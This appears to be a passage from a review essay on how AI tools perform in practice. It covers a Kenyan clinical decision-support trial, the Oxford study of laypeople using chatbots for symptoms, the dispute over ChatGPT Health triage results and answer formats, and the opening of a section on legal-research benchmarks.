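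The tool had less effect before Penda began to coach its staff. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. The software recorded warnings for the officers without the tool but didn't display them. Penda then sped up the software, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and told officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The relative reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterward, although the model stayed the same. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so independent results would be useful.

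Missing information limited the tool as well. Penda reviewed 12 safety incidents from the study period and found three in which AI Consult could not have helped, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early. But a warning can also prompt a clinician to collect missing information. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart murmur, which she says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool still depended on a clinician to listen with a stethoscope, and one case can't establish how often warnings lead to such findings.

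### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, most of them outside researchers, then ran a trial in all 16 of Penda's clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. The main outcome was "treatment failure", which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

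Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. Neither result is good evidence of an effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no difference.

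The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% without the tool to 1% with it, but that was a lot to hope for because some of the failures must have been unavoidable. If the tool prevented one failure in ten, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. Detecting that reliably would take more than 200,000 patients, by the usual formula and with the trial's own allowance for patients who share an officer. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one.

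Other results favoured the tool. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate more often when officers had the tool, with odds about 70% higher for each. Spending on antibiotics fell by around 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But the rate of correct antibiotic use among feverish patients did not change.

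The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged the officer's choice to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 71.6%. Unlike the earlier study, which included coaching, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool, so a better model might not have changed the outcome much. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had given Penda technical help and computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the research. Three of the trial's authors work at Penda and had also worked on the earlier study, and two of them hold stock options in the company, so the trial was not fully independent of Penda. However, the doctors who decided which patients counted as treatment failures did not know which officers had the tool.

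### The same country in vignettes

Many of the same researchers also tested models on written cases from Kenya. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, nurses wrote cases based on their own work, and 51 doctors and five models answered 507 of them. Just over half the doctors had less than a year's experience. Family physicians rated the answers blind from 1 to 5 in 11 areas, and the models scored higher in nine:

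| Area | Doctors | Range for the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Leaving out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |

The table's comparison between models and doctors favoured the models in several ways. The researchers told each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines, but asked the doctors to give practical advice to a nurse, who would already know the basics. The doctors wrote by hand, with a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A longer answer has more room to mention everything critical, and graders may recognise from its length that a model wrote it. Agreement between graders was mostly low. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of better performance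 in practice.

They had also removed incomplete vignettes before the test began. That is sensible when the aim is to compare answers to the same question, but it excludes the cases in which a clinician would need to ask for more information.

Unlike the trial, the vignettes can test the models' advice on its own. Every model answered the same cases as the doctors, including serious emergencies in which an experiment on patients would be hard to justify. In the trial, GPT-4o's advice reached patients only through the officers, so a weak result could be due to poor advice, ignored warnings or a main outcome that few treatment decisions would affect. The review of red warnings suggests that poor advice was the smallest of these problems. The vignettes could not have revealed the other two, because nobody had to act on the answers and there were no patients to follow up.

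## Members of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms

In Penda's clinics, a clinical officer questioned the patient, wrote the notes given to GPT-4o and decided what to do with its advice. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home have to do all of this themselves. About one American adult in six consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The paper, led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomised trial of how well people do with a chatbot's help.

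### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

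Each participant had to choose the service the patient needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right choice. Participants also had to name every medical condition relevant to their decision. Four other doctors had written lists of possible diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if it matched at least one condition on their combined list.

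The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

The chatbots did not help people choose a service. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. The chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. Fewer than 34.5% of their answers named one. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that at most about 48% of its answers did.

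### Where the right condition went missing

The models did far better without the participants, naming a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when the researchers gave them the scenarios and questions directly. The researchers also checked how often a relevant condition came up in the participants' conversations.

| Model | Model alone | Mentioned in conversation | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
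| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |

In 100 typical cases, a model working alone would name a relevant condition in 95. With users, a relevant condition would come up in about 69 conversations, and fewer than 35 users would put one in their answer. More cases would be lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition (at least 34) than before (about 26).

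To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Someone acting out the headache scenario might type "bad headache after a night out" and leave out its sudden onset, the detail that suggests bleeding around the brain. Seven of these 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 35% to 71%.

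The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

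The second loss is easier to understand from the user's side, because users had little basis for choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

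In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people tend to rely on a symptom app or chatbot to gather and analyse information, but combine it and make the final decision themselves. In the Oxford trial, this meant that people with no medical training had to decide which of two or three plausible diseases to take seriously.

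### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two tests that are easier to run could have predicted these results. For the first, they selected 236 MedQA questions that mention the conditions in the scenarios. They scored each of the three models on the questions for each of the ten scenarios, which gave 30 comparisons with the users' scores. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for choosing a service in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

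The exam scores were also largely unrelated to the users' scores. A model's good marks on gallstone questions, for example, did not mean that people would do well when they asked it about the gallstone scenario.

Some of this is probably noise. Only six of the questions concern tinnitus, so one answer changes that score by 17 points. Each of the users' scores comes from about 60 answers, so its margin of error is around 12 points. The test also mostly compares topics, not models, and three models are too few to measure rank agreement. Still, the models' order changed between measures. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when tested alone and mentioned one most often in conversation, but its users listed the fewest.

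For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o acting as a simulated user. It received the scenario and the two questions, with instructions adapted from the simulated patient in CRAFT-MD, and consulted one of the three models before answering. Across 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% for real users.

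The simulated users also behaved too uniformly. The researchers repeated each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated users chose the right service either every time or never. Real people given the same scenario and model differed from one another.

The researchers used a regression slope to measure how well simulated users' scores predicted real users' scores across scenarios. The slope is the rise in the real users' score for each extra point scored by the simulated users. For choosing a service, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only GPT-4o's was clearly above zero. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative.

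The slopes for choosing a service may make the simulation look worse than it was, because simulated scores were mostly 0% or 100%. If real users' scores ranged from 20% to 60%, even perfect agreement about which scenarios were hard would give a slope of only about 0.4. This does not explain the poor results for naming conditions, where the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

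Newer simulated users seem to share some of these faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real people on tasks from an existing benchmark for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people.

### Objections to the trial

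The fall from 94.9% for models working alone to under 34.5% for people using them probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to succeed. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models working alone listed more, as seems likely, part of the gap is due to the number of conditions listed.

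The choice of service is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option from the same five. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time alone, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time. This gap of at least 12 points is much smaller than the 60-point gap for conditions. Even with perfect communication, people would still have ended up with the wrong service in over 40% of cases, because the models themselves were wrong that often. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of triage questions like this one can also affect the result.

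Other studies suggest a similar possible benefit. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 of them. Members of the public chose the right level of care in 47.3% to 62.4% of cases, and LLMs did so in 57.8% to 76.0%.

The control group could search the web, so the trial compared chatbots with Google and health service websites and can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. On its page about the trial, the research group writes that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions, but the groups did about equally well at deciding where to go for care. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking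 a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The conflicting advice about the brain haemorrhage supports her warning, although people who searched the web also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Acting out an illness could have made the results better or worse than they would be with real patients. The participants weren't frightened or in pain, and they could have copied out the whole scenario, which would have given the model all the information it had when it worked alone. But someone who is really ill has more reason to persist than someone earning £2.25, and can answer questions about symptoms that a written scenario leaves out.

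The trial also had no group that talked to a clinician. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that human clinicians "have the upper hand" in real-world triage. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

All three models are now more than two years old. One of the trial's authors argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions for triage suggest the same problems remain. But newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice, and only another trial with real users would show whether people benefit.

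A larger trial with somewhat newer models has finished, but its results don't seem to have been published. According to the registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people took part between April and July 2025. Each read one of 48 vignettes, answered without help, and then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Because each person answered twice, the results will show whether the tool improved on their first guess, which the Oxford trial could not show. But the researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes, and search users only if they finished in under three, which could remove the hurried users who tell a chatbot least.

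### Chatbots that interview people about real symptoms

If incomplete messages are part of the problem, a chatbot could ask for what is missing. Google researchers tested this in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) on people with symptoms of their own. They analysed conversations with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, each randomly assigned to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One chatbot let the user lead, as most consumer products do. The other four interviewed the user, two with the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history and two with questions the model chose.

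The researchers counted a success when the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. The four interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The standard questions led to success in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So asking questions seems to matter more than following a doctor's script.

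Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis. Some may have misremembered it, and people with a long-standing illness may have known which symptoms to mention. The study also scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it, so it covers only the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. The larger loss in that trial came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation, so the Oxford figures don't really support Breda and colleagues' claim that the drop was largely due to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information.

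People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before getting its advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with both the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context, without knowing which was which. They rated the version that asked for context more helpful and better tailored to their situation. That version also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, which may have contributed to the ratings. Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, and users may well prefer a chatbot that asks questions even if it doesn't ask the decisive one.

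### Before the patient's problem has a clinical form

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues in August 2026, proposes testing this first stage separately. Patients often begin with a vague or mistaken idea of what is wrong, while most medical tests present a ready-made case. The paper calls this difference the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

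One of the paper's four test cases opens with a misspelled message about throwing up and "maybe food poisning". Over the next three messages, the patient mentions being thirsty, having a "sugar problem", skipping a shot and breathing strangely, then says they plan to go to sleep. The symptoms and the skipped shot together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition that can follow missed insulin. A conventional vignette would state the diabetes and the missed insulin at the start, and a model would probably recognise the danger.

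The researchers sent the four scripts to recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each script once on its own and once after a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to suitable care and provide a summary to read to a clinician. That gave 12 conversations without the instruction and 12 with it.

| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
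|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Provided a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Even without the instruction, the models usually asked questions, but often at the end of a message that had already suggested bland food or a heating pad. A patient who stopped reading early might miss the questions. The models gave premature advice mainly when the first message sounded harmless. In a case that opened with "chest hurt", by contrast, every model began with emergency warning signs. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all of the models recognised the danger.

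The scripts reveal that fact whether or not the model asks, so Hua and colleagues also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient that answered only what it was asked. In the vomiting case, the diabetes came up before a scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. The instruction made the models ask questions before advising, but not about diabetes. In the other case, a patient with a swollen calf had recently taken a long car journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The journey came up in all six conversations.

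These numbers are far too small to estimate how often chatbots miss such facts, and the researchers present the study only as a demonstration. They scored the conversations themselves, knowing which ones included the instruction, and had no harmless cases for comparison. Most people who vomit after a suspect meal don't have ketoacidosis, and a test made up largely of disguised emergencies could give a high score to a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital.

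The paper recommends that future tests start from messages like those patients type, with their spelling mistakes and wrong guesses. It also recommends scoring questioning, advice on urgency and the summary for the clinician separately, and using simulated patients alongside fixed scripts. The Oxford results are a reason to check those simulations against real people.

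## The ChatGPT Health triage dispute

A triage test sets both what the patient says and how the model may answer. In 2026, two research teams disagreed about how much the answer format explains the widely reported result that OpenAI's consumer health tool failed to send about half of emergency patients to hospital.

### Sixty vignettes and four letters

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Their results appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

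The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This made 16 variants of each vignette, or 960 messages.

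Each message told the tool to use only the information provided, explain its answer in at most 150 words and choose one letter:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: a doctor's appointment within a few weeks
- C: medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency department, immediately

It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct letters. They gave half the vignettes a single correct letter and accepted two neighbouring letters for the rest. The headline figures come from the half with one correct letter.

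| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The tool tended to choose the middle of the scale. It sent none of the home-care patients to the emergency department, so DHInsights (2026) overstated the problem when it wrote that the tool had "effectively inverted clinical risk thresholds". Across these vignettes, the tool's advice was too urgent in 119 responses and not urgent enough in 43.

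### Thirty-three responses to two illnesses

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), and those 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two illnesses. One patient has an asthma attack that has continued after four uses of a rescue inhaler. The other has diabetic ketoacidosis, which can follow missed insulin. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors, and the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results accounts for the other five. When the vignette gave only the symptoms, the tool sent the ketoacidosis patient to hospital every time.

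If these were 64 unrelated emergencies, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. But 16 variants of one vignette are nearly the same case, so the true uncertainty is much larger. A reviewer argued in the study's *Peer Review File* that a model isn't really tested 960 times if the variations hardly affect its answers.

The researchers responded to the reviewers by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. The drop shows how much the rate depends on the choice of cases, but 17% isn't a better estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies, because nobody chose the six illnesses to represent what users ask about.

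The correct answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. In the version with measurements, his oxygen is slightly low and his carbon dioxide slightly high. Fast breathing should clear carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health's response mentioned this but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for such a patient. The clinician who later checked the case for their critics did not agree that D was the only correct answer. For 12 other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, the original physicians had accepted either C or D. If they had done the same for asthma, 28 of the 33 errors would not have counted as errors.

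### The critics' first study

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro of Macquarie University in Sydney and two colleagues posted a reply titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They tested five leading models on 17 new scenarios that LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. The models answered 63.6% correctly under restrictions like those in the original test, and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and could reply freely, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding.

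One asthma case produced a much larger difference. Each model answered it 25 times in each format. When required to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

This was good evidence that forcing a model to answer with a letter can cause a failure, but not that it caused the failure Ramaswamy reported. The asthma case came from the critics, not from Ramaswamy's study. The general comparison also changed several things at once. The patient-style condition removed both the answer format and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), and some of its messages left out measurements.

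### The original vignettes in four formats

The critics then ran a second study on the 60 original vignettes, and its results pointed in the opposite direction. The current version of their paper, from October 2026, includes this study and has a more cautious title, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The critics no longer claim that natural conversation generally corrects triage failures.

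This time they tested six leading models with four formats, keeping the medical facts the same. The first was the original prompt. The second kept its wording but removed the instructions about how to answer. The third rewrote each vignette as a message from a patient. The man with ketoacidosis now says that he has been "peeing a lot", reports the results from his patient portal and asks whether he needs to be seen right away. The fourth used the same rewritten message but asked for only a one-letter answer.

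Free-text replies, unlike letter answers, need interpretation, so two LLM judges assigned each reply a letter from A to D. The judges disagreed on 11.5% of the replies.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
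| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy on patient-style messages was highest when the answer had to be a letter and lowest when it was free text. Removing the answer instructions from the original wording made little difference to overall accuracy. So neither everyday language nor free-text answers alone lowered accuracy much, but the combination did.

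The differences in overall accuracy are small, and the paper's significance tests may overstate their certainty because the tests don't account for all six models answering the same 60 vignettes. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, because C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) is an acceptable answer for 38 of the 60 vignettes, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. A model that always answered C would score 63% and miss every clear emergency.

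The emergency vignettes changed much more. This table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department, with both counts where the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's message, free text | Six models, patient's message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
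| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The last row fits poorly with the critics' first study, in which free text produced emergency advice every time on their own asthma case. It never did so on Ramaswamy's symptoms-only version. Tests of whether free text helps can evidently produce opposite results on two asthma vignettes written by different people.

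### Why "go now if" is hard to score

When the ketoacidosis patient reported only symptoms, the models' free-text replies typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis. They told him to check his glucose and ketones, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and not the conditions attached to it, so they often recorded a C. C means "within 24–48 hours", which is later than the replies advised, but the scale has no letter for "today".

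Whether this advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. If he checks his ketones and finds them high, he goes to hospital, as he should. He also goes if he has no meter and reads the advice to the end. If he stops reading at "be seen today", he may wait for an afternoon appointment. A single letter can't record all three outcomes. There is some reason to worry about the last one, because participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use correct information that a chatbot had given them.

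Most of the 720 free-text replies gave conditional advice. By a keyword count, 60% made urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. The free-text replies that counted as under-triage on the emergency vignettes all received a C, and none received a lower rating. A clinician reviewed 23 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones, and rated 20 safe.

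The critics' experiment can't establish that the models gave identical advice in both formats and only the scoring differed, because the models produced a new answer for each format. The critics acknowledge this in the paper, but they sometimes write as though the advice was identical. A model that has to choose one letter may be more likely to recommend hospital, since it can't add a condition such as "unless your ketones are normal".

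A later benchmark, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), includes asking for more information as a possible answer, which the four letters do not. It reveals a patient's story in up to three stages and lets the model reply freely at each one. GPT-5.5 then classifies the reply as asking for more information or recommending self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. For the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the correct action is to ask for more information.

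The researchers tested 11 models, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. Even with the instruction, when asking for information was the right step, only 33.5% of replies counted as doing so. The same scoring problem partly explains this. ChatGPT's reply to the dizziness message advised sitting down, listed reasons to call an ambulance and finished with several questions, and a classifier has to reduce all of that to one action. The low score is still informative, because a dizzy person reading the reply also has to settle on one action. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the cases that it later scored, so the benchmark would benefit from more checking by clinicians.

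### How small open models choose a letter

Forcing a model to answer with a letter could change how it understands the case, or only how it turns that understanding into an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used the same 60 vignettes to investigate which happens inside three small open models, whose internal activity researchers can read.

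One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of signals called features. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as medicine. The medical features the researchers identified were active while the model read the patient's story, whichever format followed. They were inactive just before the model chose its letter, when most of the measured activity related to the multiple-choice instructions.

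The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. On its scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the letter format, the scores were:

| Model | While reading the case | Just before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The scores while reading were almost the same when the model was going to answer in free text. This suggests that the format has its effect late, when the model selects an answer, but doesn't prove it, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses. In the smallest model, altering the features most closely linked to the format changed at most two of 60 answers.

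The effect of answer format on accuracy differed between models. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% with a letter and 71.7% in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% with a letter and 71.7% in free text. Qwen also did better with a letter, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The smaller Gemma often chose B, an appointment within a few weeks, when the correct answer was C. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, the model's score rose to 69.8%, so most of its problem came from the original arrangement of the options. A test that used only that arrangement would have made the model look much worse at triage than it was. Shuffling made little difference for the other two models.

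### The case for a forced choice

A reviewer had raised the main objection before publication, saying that the prompts did not resemble what a patient would write and suggesting that Ramaswamy's team let the model answer freely. The team replied in the *Peer Review File* that a fixed set of letters makes results reproducible and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. They also needed standard messages to isolate the effect of race, sex or a friend's reassurance. They acknowledge in the published paper that a single letter may not capture the hedged advice that a model would give in conversation.

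The critics' second study partly supports this defence. Free-text answers required judges, who sometimes disagreed, and produced a higher under-triage rate than the original prompt. The same reviewer's request also led to the test of textbook emergencies, which is the best evidence that the tool doesn't miss emergencies in general.

In a second, weaker argument, the authors told the reviewers that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real users give less complete information than a tidy vignette. The published paper also calls the test conservative, on the grounds that real users under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice. But in the study's data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies slightly less often without the measurements (47%) than with them (56%). That difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that missing information makes the tool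 miss more emergencies. Real users can also answer questions, which the test did not allow.

An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Medical Economics that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations with follow-up questions, which one recommendation from one message doesn't reflect. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it isn't evidence that the conversations go well. The critics acknowledge that their own free-text condition has the same flaw, because it scores the opening turn of a conversation as if it were the end. They would like a test with several turns in which the patient's answers are written in advance. Ramaswamy's team does not seem to have published a response to the critics.

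### What still holds for ChatGPT Health

The critics tested general models through programming interfaces, not ChatGPT Health. They also ran their main comparison on only one of the 16 variants, the one with no remark from a friend and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in that variant, so the fair comparison with the six models' 17% is one in four, not 52%. Four responses are very little evidence about whether the product is worse.

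The critics' first study included a smaller, more useful experiment, in which they gave GPT-5.2 the original prompt for the symptoms-only asthma vignette in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health, then running on the smaller GPT-5 mini, did so once. Both had to choose a letter, so the forced choice can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in seven of the 16 variants.

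The five responses on ketoacidosis with laboratory results also still count as errors. Nobody in the dispute doubts that this patient needs emergency care, and the tool recognised the condition but told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Five responses are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they are harder to explain away than the 28 about asthma.

The most serious finding about ChatGPT Health may concern its suicide crisis banner rather than its triage letters. The banner says "Help is available" and links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy's team tested it with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared for only four of them. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results and in none when the message included normal ones. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method. The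 critics' experiments don't affect this finding, because the banner is part of the product and not of the underlying models. The unusual wording of the prompts may have affected when the banner appeared, but a crisis warning shouldn't depend on whether someone mentions a normal blood test.

These results come from a few weeks in January 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the product since. Tests of other chatbots don't show a consistent tendency to overstate or understate urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 97.1% of the wrong answers were too urgent, although those chatbots also received each case in one message. On respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in four of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini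 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

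## Legal research and drafting tested on lawyers' work

Clients consulting a lawyer skip facts that seem unimportant and forget to attach the contract, much as patients leave things out when they describe symptoms to a chatbot. The bar exam avoids this problem because it gives candidates everything they need.

In practice, a lawyer also has to find the controlling authority, the statute or court decision that binds the court concerned. This depends on the place and the date. A judge in Virginia doesn't have to follow a ruling from Ohio, and advice that relied on the abortion case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* went out of date in 2022, when the Supreme Court overruled it. When courts disagree or none has decided the point, the lawyer has to say that the law is unsettled and still recommend what to do. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal tasks, grades this kind of strategic awareness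 separately from legal reasoning.

### A client with two broken trailers

A sample question in *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on a fact that a client might not mention. A Virginia haulage company leased two refrigerated trailers, and both broke down after four months. The manufacturer then went bankrupt and stopped honouring its warranty. The lease contains no warranty from the leasing company and makes the payments "absolute and unconditional". The haulier has stopped paying, and the question is whether it can do so and whether the leasing company is responsible for the defects.

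The answer to both questions is no. The haulier chose the trailers itself, the leasing company bought them only to lease them out, and the haulier received a copy of the purchase contract before signing. Under Virginia law, those facts make the agreement a "finance lease", in which the leasing company is more like a lender than a supplier. The haulier's duty to pay became irrevocable when it accepted the trailers.

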